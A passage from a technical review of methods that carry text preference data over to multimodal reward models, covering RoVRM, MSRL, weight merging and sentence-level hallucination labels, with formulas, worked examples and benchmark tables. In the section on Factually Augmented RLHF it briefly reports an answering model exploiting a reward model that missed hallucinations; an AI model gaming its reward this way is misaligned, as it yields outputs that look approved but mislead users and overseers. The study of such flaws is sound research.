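One published example shows how a preference learned from text could reduce hallucinations without better vision. The question is which brand of blueberry yogurt appears in a picture. When choosing among several answers, the ordinary visual reward model selected "Chobani", while RoVRM selected one saying that the brand could not be determined without more information. A reward model could prefer the second answer because it expresses uncertainty, without reading the label any better.

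GPT-4 graded the answers in UltraFeedback, so any preferences that RoVRM carries over from text to images are GPT-4's and not strictly human. Cui and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on these grades against four sets of human preferences about text. It agreed with people on 66.8% of pairs on average, so the grades capture human preferences only in part.

### Two gaps and three phases

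Wang and colleagues name two obstacles to transfer, the task gap and the modality gap. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same group, defines the task gap as a difference in task structure and the modality gap as a difference between text and multimodal inputs.

An illustration in the RoVRM paper shows the task gap. The text-only task is to find the next number in the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, and a model can check the answer, 126, by arithmetic. The visual task is to describe a photograph of mangosteens. To judge a description, the model has to compare the claims in it with evidence in the prompt, which the number problem doesn't require. Even if the tasks were identical, the modality gap would remain, because the evidence would be words in one case and image features in the other.

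RoVRM starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B and trains in three phases. Phase one uses text-only pairs from UltraFeedback, phase two uses caption-based pairs to bridge the task gap, and phase three uses visual pairs from RLAIF-V to bridge the modality gap. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, is 0.00002 in phase one and a twentieth of that in phases two and three. The lower rate helps preserve what the model learned from text.

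UltraFeedback has four graded answers to each prompt, so phase one can use whole rankings as well as pairs. For rankings, Wang and colleagues give an extension of the Bradley-Terry loss called the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. If r_1 to r_k are the scores of the answers from best to worst, the loss is

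loss = −Σ_i log [ e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_(i+1)) + … + e^(r_k)) ]

Suppose three answers, from best to worst, have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of choosing the best answer first is 0.67, and the probability of then choosing the second over the third is 0.73. The loss is −log 0.67 − log 0.73, or about 0.72. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

The following example illustrates how phases two and three differ. A photograph shows a boy flying a red kite on a beach, with a dog beside him and an empty sea behind. The request is "Describe this picture." The chosen answer reads "A boy flies a red kite on a beach while a dog runs beside him." The rejected answer adds "and a sailing boat passes in the distance."

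In phase two, a caption replaces the photograph: "A boy in a blue shirt flies a red kite on a sandy beach. A small white dog runs next to him, and the sea behind them is empty." The reward model can find the error from the text alone, because the sailing boat in the answer contradicts the empty sea in the caption. Over thousands of such pairs, it can learn to compare each claim in an answer with a description of the scene.

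In phase three, the photograph replaces the caption, while the request, the answers and the label stay the same. The reward model should still compare claims with evidence, but this works only if the image features show that the sea is empty. If they are unclear about what is on the horizon, the model has no reliable basis for scoring the answers. Phases one and two cannot improve those features, because no image passes through the vision encoder or the projector until phase three.

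The captions can be incomplete. The caption in the mangosteen illustration leaves out the wooden table that the chosen answer mentions, but it is still enough to show that the rejected answer, which suggests a pitaya, is worse.

If the wording alone shows which answer in a phase-three visual pair is better, the model could learn a text-only shortcut and ignore the photograph. To reduce this risk, *RLAIF-V* draws all the answers to a prompt from one model with the same settings, so that good and bad answers share a style. It also removes pairs with very short chosen answers until chosen and rejected answers differ in average length by less than one word. On Object HalBench, a model trained on pairs with a shared style hallucinated in 10.1% of its answers, compared with 25.7% for one trained on pairs without it. RoVRM's visual data should therefore contain fewer shortcuts than POVID, though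 these precautions cannot rule them out.

### Selecting text pairs by their effect on the model

Some text preferences could conflict with what a visual reward model needs. The preferred story in a pair might be the more inventive one, whereas a description of a photograph should contain nothing invented. Wang and colleagues therefore select text pairs whose effect on the model resembles that of the data in the next phase. They adapt a method that Xia, Malladi and colleagues developed in *LESS* (2024) for choosing instruction-tuning examples.

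The method compares gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example contains one number for each trainable weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. A small step on example A, with learning rate η, changes the loss on example B by approximately

−η × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights and a caption-based pair has the gradient (1, 1). A text pair with the gradient (2, 1) gives a product of 3, so a step with η = 0.01 lowers the loss on the caption-based pair by about 0.03. A text pair with the gradient (−2, 1) gives −1, and training on it raises that loss by about 0.01. The first text pair is useful preparation for phase two, and the second is slightly harmful.

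Gradients are informative only if the reward model has already learned something about preferences, so the procedure starts with a short warm-up. To select text data, Wang and colleagues train a reward model on 2,000 samples from the text data and 3,000 from the caption-based data. They use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They then compute a gradient for every candidate and target sample.

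Even with LoRA, each gradient is too long to store and compare efficiently for tens of thousands of samples. Multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers shortens it to 8,192 values. This random projection loses some detail, but by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, it approximately preserves the distances between gradients with high probability.

Xia and colleagues rank candidates by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. Wang and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. For example, suppose half the sand in a pile is at position 1 and half at position 3, and the target has half at 2 and half at 5. Moving the first half to 2 and the second to 5 takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 units of work. Moving the first half to 5 and the second to 2 would take 2.5, so the optimal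 transport distance is 1.5.

Each text sample then receives the score

c_i = (1/N) × Σ_j OT(g_i, g_j)

where g_i is its shortened gradient, the g_j are the gradients of N = 5,000 representative samples from the next phase, and OT is the optimal transport distance.

The score measures the difference between how a text sample would change the reward model and how the next phase's samples would change it. A low score marks the sample as good preparation for that phase. The score does not compare topics, so a sample about arithmetic can score better than one about photography.

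The case for optimal transport here is less clear than the case for gradients. *Get more for less* (2024) had used it to compare whole datasets, which are naturally distributions. A single gradient is one point, and the optimal transport distance between two points is the ordinary distance between them. Yet Wang and colleagues got different results with the two measures, so their calculation must treat the values within each gradient as a distribution. They do not explain why that should predict transfer better than the gradient's direction, which is what matters in the formula for the change in loss.

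Wang and colleagues select data backwards from the last phase, first choosing the caption-based samples closest to the visual data, then the text samples closest to those caption-based samples. This keeps the visual task as the target throughout. The final training set includes 20,000 text samples and 10,000 caption-based ones. They report that selection takes about 51 GPU-hours, mostly to compute gradients.

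### Results with best-of-8 sampling

Wang and colleagues tested RoVRM by best-of-8 sampling, with LLaVA-1.5 as the answering model. They compared it with an ordinary visual reward model trained only on the RLAIF-V pairs, and with a version of RoVRM whose text and caption samples they picked at random. The table gives the hallucination rates in per cent for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5.

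| Reward model | AMBER, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 7B | Object HalBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 37.2 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Visual data only | 29.0 | 26.6 | 35.3 | 32.7 |
| RoVRM, random selection | 26.9 | 25.7 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| RoVRM, full method | 23.9 | 22.8 | 30.4 | 26.8 |

The paper highlights a 13.2-point reduction in the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER, from 37.1% with no reward model to 23.9% with RoVRM. An ordinary visual reward model already achieves 8.1 points of that reduction, so the added text and captions, together with the selection method, account for the remaining 5.1 points. For the 13B model, they account for 3.8 points.

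AMBER is a better test than Object HalBench because RLAIF-V's training images include photographs from COCO, which also supplies Object HalBench's images. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who created AMBER, chose images from test sets and copyright-free collections to avoid pictures that models had trained on. According to *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026), AMBER's images cover 337 types of object. But its hallucination rate counts only objects, so the rate would not improve if a reward model got better at detecting wrong colours or positions.

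RoVRM lowered the hallucination rate without favouring answers that mention fewer things. The answers chosen from the 7B model covered 53.2% of the annotated objects, compared with 50.8% when the ordinary reward model was used. For the 13B model, coverage rose from 51.4% to 53.6%. A general preference for caution, as in the yogurt example, would more likely have reduced coverage.

With 1,004 images, the difference between two AMBER rates has a margin of error of roughly four points if the answers are treated as independent. The real margin is probably smaller because every system describes the same images. The 5.1-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of images, but the 3.8-point gain is borderline on its own. On MMHal-Bench, the rate for the 7B model fell from 47.9% to 40.6%, a difference of only seven questions out of 96.

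The consistency of the results is more persuasive than any single result. In further tests with LLaVA-NeXT, a newer family of answering models, RoVRM produced an AMBER rate of 32.8% at 7 billion parameters, compared with 44.3% for the ordinary reward model. At 13 billion, the rates were 40.2% with RoVRM and 44.0% with the ordinary model. The smaller model's coverage was also lower with RoVRM, at 59.2% compared with 60.9%, so part of its large gain may come from describing less of each image.

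Two human evaluators also compared the answers RoVRM selected with those the ordinary reward model selected, using prompts from LLaVA-Bench and MM-Instruct, which test general helpfulness. They preferred RoVRM's choice in 60 cases and the ordinary model's in 35, with 64 ties. This supports the broader claim that text preferences improve judgement of answers about images, but the evaluators were not counting hallucinations.

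### How much the selection method adds

Random selection also lowered the AMBER rate for all four answering models, so the added data appears useful even without careful selection. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, careful selection lowered the rate by another 3.0 points. Wang and colleagues also tried other distance measures with this model. Optimal transport gave 23.9%, compared with 25.7% for cosine similarity, 26.4% for Kullback-Leibler divergence and 27.9% for Euclidean distance.

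Training on all the text and caption data, without selection, gave a rate of 25.1%. Optimal transport was the only selection measure that did better, and its 1.2-point advantage is well within the margin of error. Selection may still be worthwhile because it greatly reduces the training data in the first two phases.

Research on instruction tuning gives similar reasons for caution. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of representing examples and choosing among them. Gradients were the only representation in which closeness to the target reliably predicted a lower loss on it. But a lower loss did not always mean better performance on the task, and random subsets often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially when the subsets were larger. Optimal transport gave modest gains with larger subsets from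 one pool of data, but this did not hold for another pool. The experiments did not involve preference pairs, but they make it plausible that gradients are a sound basis for selection and that the choice of distance measure matters less than RoVRM's results suggest.

### Removing the text phase or the caption phase

Wang and colleagues removed phases one and two separately, repeating best-of-8 sampling with LLaVA-1.5-7B each time. Together with the ordinary reward model, these tests cover all four combinations of text and caption data.

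| Data used before the visual pairs | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| Captions only | 26.7% |
| Text only | 24.9% |
| Text, then captions | 23.9% |

Text-only data lowered the rate by 4.1 points without captions and by 2.8 points with them. Captions lowered it by 2.3 points without text-only data and by 1.0 point with it. The effects of the two kinds of data partly overlap, and text-only data has the larger effect. Differences this small are uncertain, particularly the 1.0-point reduction from adding captions after the text phase.

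Phase one had a larger effect on helpfulness than on hallucinations. Without it, the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 82.0 to 71.3, below the ordinary visual reward model's 73.6. On AMBER, the version without phase one was still better than the ordinary model. So the text phase accounts for the whole gain in helpfulness but only about half of the gain on hallucinations. One would expect this pattern if the model mainly learns general standards for answers from text, and learns less about checking them against a picture.

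### Visual information in the captions

The captions make it harder to attribute the full gain to text preferences, because they add visual information from outside the model. Humans wrote the captions for COCO images, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the rest. GPT-4o-mini describes images more accurately than LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model underlying RoVRM, with a hallucination rate on AMBER of 18.5% compared with 37.1%. If LLaVA-1.5-7B cannot detect whether there is a boat on the horizon, a caption can supply that detail and let the reward model learn from a pair that would otherwise be ambiguous.

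Phase two also takes its answers and labels from the same dataset as phase three, so the reward model trains on some of them twice. Some of the benefit could come from this repetition, which also gives the model a second opportunity to learn any text-only shortcuts in the answers. Replacing the caption phase with an extra pass over the same pairs with their images would have shown how much repetition matters.

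The version without phase two avoids most of these problems. It used text-only data and then visual data, and its hallucination rate of 24.9% was 4.1 points below that of the ordinary reward model. The captions therefore cannot explain most of the improvement. They may still have influenced it indirectly, because the standard procedure selects text samples by their distance from caption-based ones. GPT-4's grades of the text in UltraFeedback also come from a stronger model, but they contain no information about the pictures.

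### Applying the same phases to direct preference optimisation

The three phases also work without a reward model. Wang and colleagues ran direct preference optimisation on the answering model with text-only pairs, then caption-based pairs, then visual pairs, and compared the result with ordinary direct preference optimisation on visual pairs alone.

On AMBER, the ordinary method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 37.1% to 22.2%, and the three-phase version lowered it to 17.6%. The 13B model's rate fell from 37.2% to 15.7% with the ordinary method and to 12.8% with three phases. Coverage was slightly higher with three phases, at 50.7% against 49.6% for the 7B model and 49.8% against 49.2% for the 13B model, so shorter or vaguer descriptions do not explain the lower hallucination rates of the three-phase version.

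The extra reductions of 4.6 and 2.9 points are similar to those from best-of-8 sampling, which suggests that the benefit of text preferences is not limited to one way of using them. But direct preference optimisation changes how the model writes. Training on text could make it less inclined to add unsupported details without making it better at recognising them in an answer it is given, which is what a visual reward model has to do.

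## Two other ways to carry text preferences over: reinforcement learning on text and merged weights

RoVRM carries text preferences over to images by training one reward model on text pairs and then on visual ones. MSRL instead teaches a generative reward model to reason about preferences in text before it judges images. Model merging combines the weights of a trained text reward model with those of a vision-language model, without further training.

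### Reinforcement learning on text preferences

MSRL (Multi-Stage Reinforcement Learning) comes largely from the group behind RoVRM. Wang and colleagues released it in March 2026 and published it at that year's CVPR, a computer vision conference. Their reward model reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and then names the better one. Reinforcement learning can improve such a model because each choice can be checked against a preference label. But this training needs many labelled pairs, and visual pairs are scarce, so Wang and colleagues do most of it on text.

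They start from InternVL3.5, an open vision-language model, and fine-tune it on 40,000 text examples from HelpSteer3, a human-annotated dataset. Each example includes a rationale, a written explanation of why one answer is better. This teaches the model to present its reasoning and verdict in a fixed format. The researchers then train the model with reinforcement learning on 400,000 text pairs. They use only the pairs' labels, not the machine-written rationales that come with them, because they had found that imitating rationales on a large scale generalised less well than reinforcement learning. They freeze the vision encoder and the projector throughout the text stage.

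Each judgement earns a reward with two parts:

reward = format + accuracy

Format is 1 if the judgement follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The model is trained with GRPO, using eight judgements per pair. Suppose all eight follow the layout but only five choose the right answer. Those five earn 2 each and the other three earn 1, for an average of 1.625. Training makes the five more probable because they are 0.375 above the average, and the three less probable because they are 0.625 below it. If all eight were right, every reward would equal the average and the pair would provide no training signal.

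The accuracy reward depends on the verdict, not the reasoning. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so a judgement based on a false claim can still earn the full reward.

### From captions to images

For the caption-based stage, the researchers took about 19,400 labelled visual preference pairs and had GPT-5 write a caption to replace each image or video. Only 5,000 of these pairs concern answers about still images. The rest concern video or the quality of generated images, because MSRL is meant to judge these too. This stage adds a third part to the reward, worth 0.2, for correctly naming the type of task. It also keeps some text pairs from the previous stage so that the model does not forget what it learned there.

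A distillation step then moves the model from captions to images. The caption-trained model writes several judgements of a pair of answers using the image's caption, and a filter picks one for the model to imitate. The filter discards judgements that disagree with the majority verdict or break the required layout, then picks the one the model was most confident in. For example, if six of eight judgements favour answer A and one of those six breaks the layout, the filter picks from the other five. The model then learns to produce the caption and the chosen judgement when it sees the image instead of the caption, so it describes a picture before judging answers about it.

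The filter does not use the preference label, and a majority can be wrong. If GPT-5's caption left out a glass of water, all eight judgements might treat a correct mention of the glass as a hallucination, and the filter would still pass one on. Distillation also teaches the model to write descriptions like GPT-5's. As with RoVRM's captions, some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger model's visual information.

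The last stage is reinforcement learning on about 20,000 multimodal examples with their images or videos, 8,000 of them about still images. In one published example, the question is what protects a building from the people outside. The finished model first describes a red-brick facade with white-framed windows. It then marks down one answer on the grounds that the picture does not support its assumptions of a large crowd and a historic building. The model uses its written description as evidence, so an error in the description could lead directly to a wrong verdict.

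### How much MSRL gained, and from which stages

The main comparison uses the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. The two baselines were trained on the same multimodal preference data as MSRL but did not go through the text stage. The VL-RewardBench figures are macro accuracies.

| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative baseline | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Generative baseline | 66.6% | 76.2% |
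| MSRL | 75.9% | 80.5% |
| MSRL, majority of 16 judgements | 77.5% | 81.3% |

On VL-RewardBench, about two thirds of the 9.3-point gain in macro accuracy over the generative baseline came from general requests rather than hallucination pairs. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points on general requests, from 57.2% to 75.4%, but by only 3.7 points on hallucination pairs. Macro accuracy gives each group of pairs equal weight, however many pairs it contains. If every pair is weighted equally instead, the gain is 6.4 points.

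Multimodal RewardBench shows a similar pattern. Accuracy on safety rose from 84.3% to 96.4%, which accounts for 3.0 of the 4.3 points gained overall. Accuracy on visual question answering rose by 1.3 points. The combined score for general and reasoning questions, which includes the pairs about visual errors in long answers, fell from 65.7% to 64.2%. A model can learn much about safe answers from text, so we would expect these results if MSRL mainly transfers standards that do not depend on the picture.

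Wang and colleagues also removed one stage at a time and measured macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

| Stage removed | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | |
| Text stage | 68.8% | 7.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning on captions | 74.3% | 1.6 points |
| Distillation from captions to images | 73.4% | 2.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning on multimodal data | 72.6% | 3.3 points |

Removing the text stage causes the largest drop, 7.1 points, but it also removes the 40,000 supervised examples that teach the model to write a judgement. The drop therefore reflects the loss of both those examples and the 400,000 text pairs. The gap between the generative baseline and MSRL also reflects more than text preferences, because the baseline learned to output labels by imitation, without rationales or reinforcement learning.

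A fairer baseline would be a model that writes out its reasoning and is trained by reinforcement learning on visual preferences alone. UnifiedReward-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model, fits that description and scored 72.2% on VL-RewardBench and 72.5% on Multimodal RewardBench. MSRL scored 3.7 and 8.0 points higher, though the two were built on different vision-language models. Zhang et al. (2026) trained another candidate, R1-Reward, by reinforcement learning on 200,000 preference examples. Its macro accuracy of 71.4% comes from the original evaluation, which used a fixed answer order, so it is a poor basis for comparison.

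Without the last stage, MSRL still beat the generative baseline by 6.0 points. This version also used visual data, since it was trained on images during distillation and the labels in its caption-based stage came from visual preference pairs.

### Merging a text reward model into a vision-language model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, combine the weights of a text reward model with those of a vision-language model, without further training. (This is a different Li from those behind VL-RewardBench and the work on shortcuts.) Many vision-language models contain a language model that began as an ordinary text model. If the reward model began as the same text model, its layers match those of the language model, and their weights can be combined number by number.

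In their experiments, they merge Llama-3.2-Vision, a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, with one of two text reward models, Tulu-2.5-RM or Tulu-3-RM. All three descend from the text model Llama-3.1-8B. The vision-language model supplies the vision encoder and the adapter that feeds in image information, and the text reward model supplies the scoring layer. Only the language layers in between and a few word embeddings combine weights from both models.

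The simplest method is a weighted average. If w_vision is a weight in the vision-language model and w_reward is the matching weight in the text reward model, then

w_merged = λ × w_vision + (1 − λ) × w_reward

Task arithmetic instead works with changes from the shared starting point, w_start:

w_merged = w_start + λ × (w_vision − w_start) + λ × (w_reward − w_start)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.60 in the vision-language model and 0.46 in the reward model, so the changes from Llama are +0.10 and −0.04. A weighted average with λ = 0.5 gives 0.53, which includes half of each change. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 gives 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.56, which includes both in full. A weighted average can keep more of one change only by losing some of the other, which may be why it did worst in the experiments.

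Two further methods edit the changes before adding them, to reduce interference between the models:

w_merged = w_start + λ × f(w_vision − w_start, d) + λ × f(w_reward − w_start, d)

Here d is the share of changes that f keeps. TIES keeps the largest changes. If the changes to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps only those whose sign has the larger total. In the example, it keeps +0.10 and drops −0.04, so with λ = 1 the merged weight is 0.60 and the reward model doesn't affect it.

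DARE keeps a random fraction d of the changes and divides them by d to make up for the ones it drops. If d = 0.4, a surviving +0.10 becomes +0.25 and a surviving −0.04 becomes −0.10. The weight ends up at 0.50 if neither change survives, 0.75 if only the first does, 0.40 if only the second does, and 0.65 if both do. The average over many draws is 0.56, the same as in task arithmetic, so the errors in individual weights tend to cancel out across the model.

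### Results with and without the image

The table gives overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench. Each merged model appears twice, once with the image and once with the image removed at test time.

| Merging method | Tulu-2.5, image | Tulu-2.5, no image | Tulu-3, image | Tulu-3, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reward model alone | – | 38.9% | – | 43.0% |
| Weighted average | 51.0% | 39.8% | 51.5% | 51.0% |
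| Task arithmetic | 57.9% | 44.9% | 63.7% | 50.5% |
| TIES | 56.2% | 42.7% | 66.0% | 46.8% |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7% | 44.5% | 65.4% | 53.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 57.4% | 45.6% | 63.2% | 49.0% |

Llama-3.2-Vision scored 42.9% when prompted to judge, so both models being merged scored below the 50% expected from guessing, as small models often do on VL-RewardBench. Merging by weighted average only matched guessing, but the other merging methods clearly beat it. The best result, 66.0%, about equals GPT-4o's 65.8%.

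Li and colleagues also had Llama-3.2-Vision describe each image and gave the description to the text reward model. This scored 43.8% with Tulu-2.5 and 46.7% with Tulu-3, well below the merged models. So the merged models appear to use more information from the image than a short description contains.

The image helped most on the hallucination pairs, as it should. Removing it cost nine of the ten merged models between 18 and 34 points on those pairs. The TIES merge with Tulu-3, for example, fell from 74.1% to 40.6%. The weighted average with Tulu-3 was the exception and lost 1.1 points. On reasoning pairs, no model lost more than 4.4 points.

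One of their examples asks what is still on a tray. The correct answer mentions two portions of fries, and the false one mentions two hot dogs and some fries. Tulu-2.5 alone, which had no access to the image, scored the correct answer 0.57 and the false one 1.21. After task arithmetic, the scores were 2.47 and 0.55.

Results were less encouraging on the 400 RLAIF-V pairs that Li and colleagues used to choose λ and d. The most accurate setting of any method reached only 58.0%. Many settings were within a few points of 50%, and the margin of error is about five points, so the test gave little basis for choosing among them. The merged models may be poor at distinguishing between RLAIF-V's answers, which share a style, or the machine-made labels may be too noisy to measure the models' ability.

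Best-of-8 sampling also gave mixed results. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, picking an answer at random was right 48.2% of the time. Merges with Tulu-2.5 raised this to 54.7–64.2%. Four of the five merges with Tulu-3 did worse than random, with the lowest at 28.3%. Tulu-3 alone scored 27.4%, so merging seems to have carried over its faults on short answers along with its strengths. On the standard version of MMMU-Pro, merged models scored 27.8–31.6%, compared with 29.2% for a random pick, and they usually scored slightly higher without the image. These tests do not measure hallucinations in the selected answers, and Li and colleagues did not use the merged models for reinforcement learning.

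Llama-3.2-Vision may also be unusually easy to merge. Meta kept its language model frozen while training the adapter, so its language layers differ from Llama-3.1-8B only through instruction tuning on text. Other vision-language models adjust their language layers to images. Merging could disturb those adjustments, but Li and colleagues tested only Llama models.

### What each method assumes and costs

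RoVRM, MSRL and merging rest on different assumptions about where a model stores preferences. RoVRM relies on preferences sitting in the language layers and scoring layer and surviving gentle training on other data. For MSRL, the assumption is that preferences are a way of reasoning in words, which the model can apply to a picture after describing it. Merging relies on preference learning changing the weights in a way that can be added to other changes, provided both models started from the same weights. Results with DARE support this assumption, since merged models still performed well when the method kept only 20% or 40% of the changes.

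In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) froze a vision-language model and trained only a small scoring head. Accuracy was 5.8 points higher when they attached the head to an intermediate layer than when they attached it to the last layer. Much of the information needed to judge a response may therefore already be present in the intermediate layers, whereas merged models take their score from the last layer.

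The practical demands differ even more.

| | Text preference data | Labelled visual pairs | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoVRM | 20,000 selected samples | 10,000 with captions, then pairs from RLAIF-V | About 51 GPU-hours to select data, plus three training phases |
| MSRL | 440,000 examples | About 19,400 with captions and 20,000 with images or videos | Eight written judgements per pair during reinforcement learning |
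| Merging | None beyond what trained the text reward model | 400, only to choose settings | 1.5 to 6 CPU-hours and about 1.5 GPU-hours per method |

One pass through MSRL's text pairs requires 3.2 million written judgements. The trained model is also slower than RoVRM or a merged model because it writes a description and a comparison before every verdict. Merging takes by far the least compute, but it requires an existing text reward model trained from the right starting point. Li and colleagues could not find a suitable one for Qwen, another widely used model family.

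Merging is also the clearest test of whether text preferences can transfer, because it adds no captions from a stronger model and no training on visual preferences that could explain its gains. MSRL is more accurate on VL-RewardBench, but it has many components, so the contribution of text is harder to isolate.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using one reward model for text inputs and another for multimodal inputs. They found that adding multimodal data did not improve a reward model's judgement of text. Keeping the models separate prevents interference between them, but also gives up any benefit of text preferences for judging answers about images.

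### Related work on text-trained judges and merging

In *Flex-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) had already tested how well a model could judge multimodal answers when its preference training used only written reasoning about text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,000 written judgements of text answers, and its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 36.3% to 48.6%. A version that gave its verdict before its reasoning reached only 39.3%, so most of the gain depended on reasoning first. This supports the idea behind MSRL, but 48.6% is still no better than guessing on that benchmark. Ko and colleagues kept the dataset small partly because training on more text made the model worse at multimodal judging.

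Later studies of merging mostly concern models that answer questions rather than judge answers. *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) merged specialised text models into vision-language models. Task arithmetic and DARE consistently worked best, which agrees with most of the results for reward models. Merging generally worked well for following instructions and for transfer between languages, but poorly for mathematical reasoning. *Bring Reason to Vision* had earlier reported that merging transfers reasoning, so whether reasoning transfers probably depends on the models and the method.

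The most worrying result for hallucinations comes from *MergeHEIR* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which used eight methods to merge vision-language models specialised in charts, geometry, reading text and answering visual questions. Every merged model had a higher hallucination rate on AMBER than the average of the models that went into it. The mean rate rose from 33.5% to 54.4% at 3 billion parameters and from 20.8% to 25.4% at 7 billion. All the specialised models shared one frozen vision encoder, so the damage must lie in how the language layers use the encoder's output. These models write answers, and a merged reward model might not be affected in the same way. The image-removal tests show that merged reward models use the picture, but not whether they use it as well as they could have without merging.

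*Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning on text with merging. The method computes how reinforcement learning on mathematics changed a text model's weights. It keeps only the largest component of the change in each weight matrix, scales it up to the size of the whole change and merges it into a vision-language model. With Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, rose from 75.0% to 81.0%. Merging the full change in the same way gave 76.7%, and merging random components of the same size gave an average of 74.1%. The selective method beat full merging in 12 of 15 comparisons across three model families.

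Ji and colleagues did not test reward models. Applying the same method to the weight change from MSRL's text stage could show whether text preferences learned by reinforcement learning transfer without any visual training.

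## The view that judging hallucinations requires visual evidence

RoVRM, MSRL and model merging all use text to improve a reward model's judgement. Other researchers think a reward model needs better access to what the image shows, or training labels that identify the exact error, because whether an answer contains a visual hallucination depends on the image.

The answer "There are two flowers" is correct for a photograph of two flowers and a hallucination for a photograph of one. A judge that relies on wording must give it the same score in both cases. Text-only preference data can train a model to prefer accurate answers, but it contains no photographs and so gives no practice in telling one flower from two. When Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a judge, it had misread the picture in nearly half of the pairs it ranked wrongly, and better general standards would not correct those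 errors.

General preference labels also reveal little about where an answer goes wrong. Suppose one description makes nine true claims and one false one, and another makes only three claims, all true. Someone who values detail might prefer the first, and the label would reward an answer that contains a hallucination. If the label favours the second, it still doesn't show which of the first description's ten claims was false. A reward model has to learn this from many pairs that also differ in length, tone and helpfulness.

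### Sentence labels and captions in 2023

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) describes M-HalDetect, an early dataset with more precise labels, first released in 2023. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, wrote four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators marked the parts of each description as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning subjective interpretation that the picture cannot confirm or refute.

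To build the reward model, the researchers replaced InstructBLIP's word-predicting layer with a classifier that labels each sentence at its last token. It classified 79.2% of sentences correctly with two classes, accurate and inaccurate, and 71.4% with analysis as a third. A version that classified parts of sentences reached 83.9% and 77.2%. But the researchers supplied the point where each part ended, which isn't known for a new answer, so they used only the sentence-level model to select answers. They chose the three-class version because the two-class one gave analysis very high scores and so favoured descriptions with more opinion and fewer facts.

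If p_i is the probability that sentence i contains no hallucination, a description of n sentences receives the score

score = −(1/n) × Σ_i log p_i

and the lowest score wins. Three sentences with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.47, while three with 0.8 each score 0.22. One doubtful sentence is enough to make the first description lose.

People then checked descriptions of 50 new photographs. They judged 71% of InstructBLIP's factual content truthful without the reward model, 82% with best-of-16 sampling and 87% with best-of-64. Keeping the worst of 64 descriptions instead gave 53%. The reward model also improved descriptions from models whose outputs were not in its training data. With best-of-16 sampling, truthful content rose from 80.5% to 83.4% for LLaVA and from 47.6% to 70.7% for mPLUG-Owl.

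The labels were also useful without a reward model. Gunjal and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation to make accurate passages more probable and inaccurate ones less so, which brought truthful content to 83%. When they also penalised analysis, the gain disappeared. They suspect that InstructBLIP often ended a description with a sentence of analysis, so discouraging analysis made the model keep writing after it had run out of accurate content.

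In the same year, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model more evidence instead of finer labels. The answering model had been exploiting a reward model that missed hallucinations, so they developed Factually Augmented RLHF, in which the reward model receives written facts alongside the image, both in training and in use. These facts are five human-written captions for a COCO photograph, or three written explanations of the correct answer for a question from A-OKVQA, a question-answering dataset. If an answer mentions a surfboard and all five captions describe a kitchen, the reward model can detect the error even if it has misread the photograph.

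The method also subtracts reward for long answers and for wrong choices on questions with known answers. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 both before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 2.1 after the augmented version. The comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties, and the test has only 96 questions.

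Later systems have overtaken both. InstructBLIP is obsolete, although researchers still use M-HalDetect to test new detectors. *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AMBER hallucination rate of 46.6% for LLaVA-RLHF, the model Sun and colleagues produced, and 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5, which had no preference training. LLaVA-RLHF is built on an older LLaVA design, which may explain part of the difference. The caption method also has a practical limit, because most new photographs do not come with five human-written captions.

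### Correcting, checking and inserting errors

Three widely used datasets, RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and POVID, obtain hallucination labels in different ways. A model might describe a photograph of two bicycles against a wall as "Three bicycles lean against a wall."

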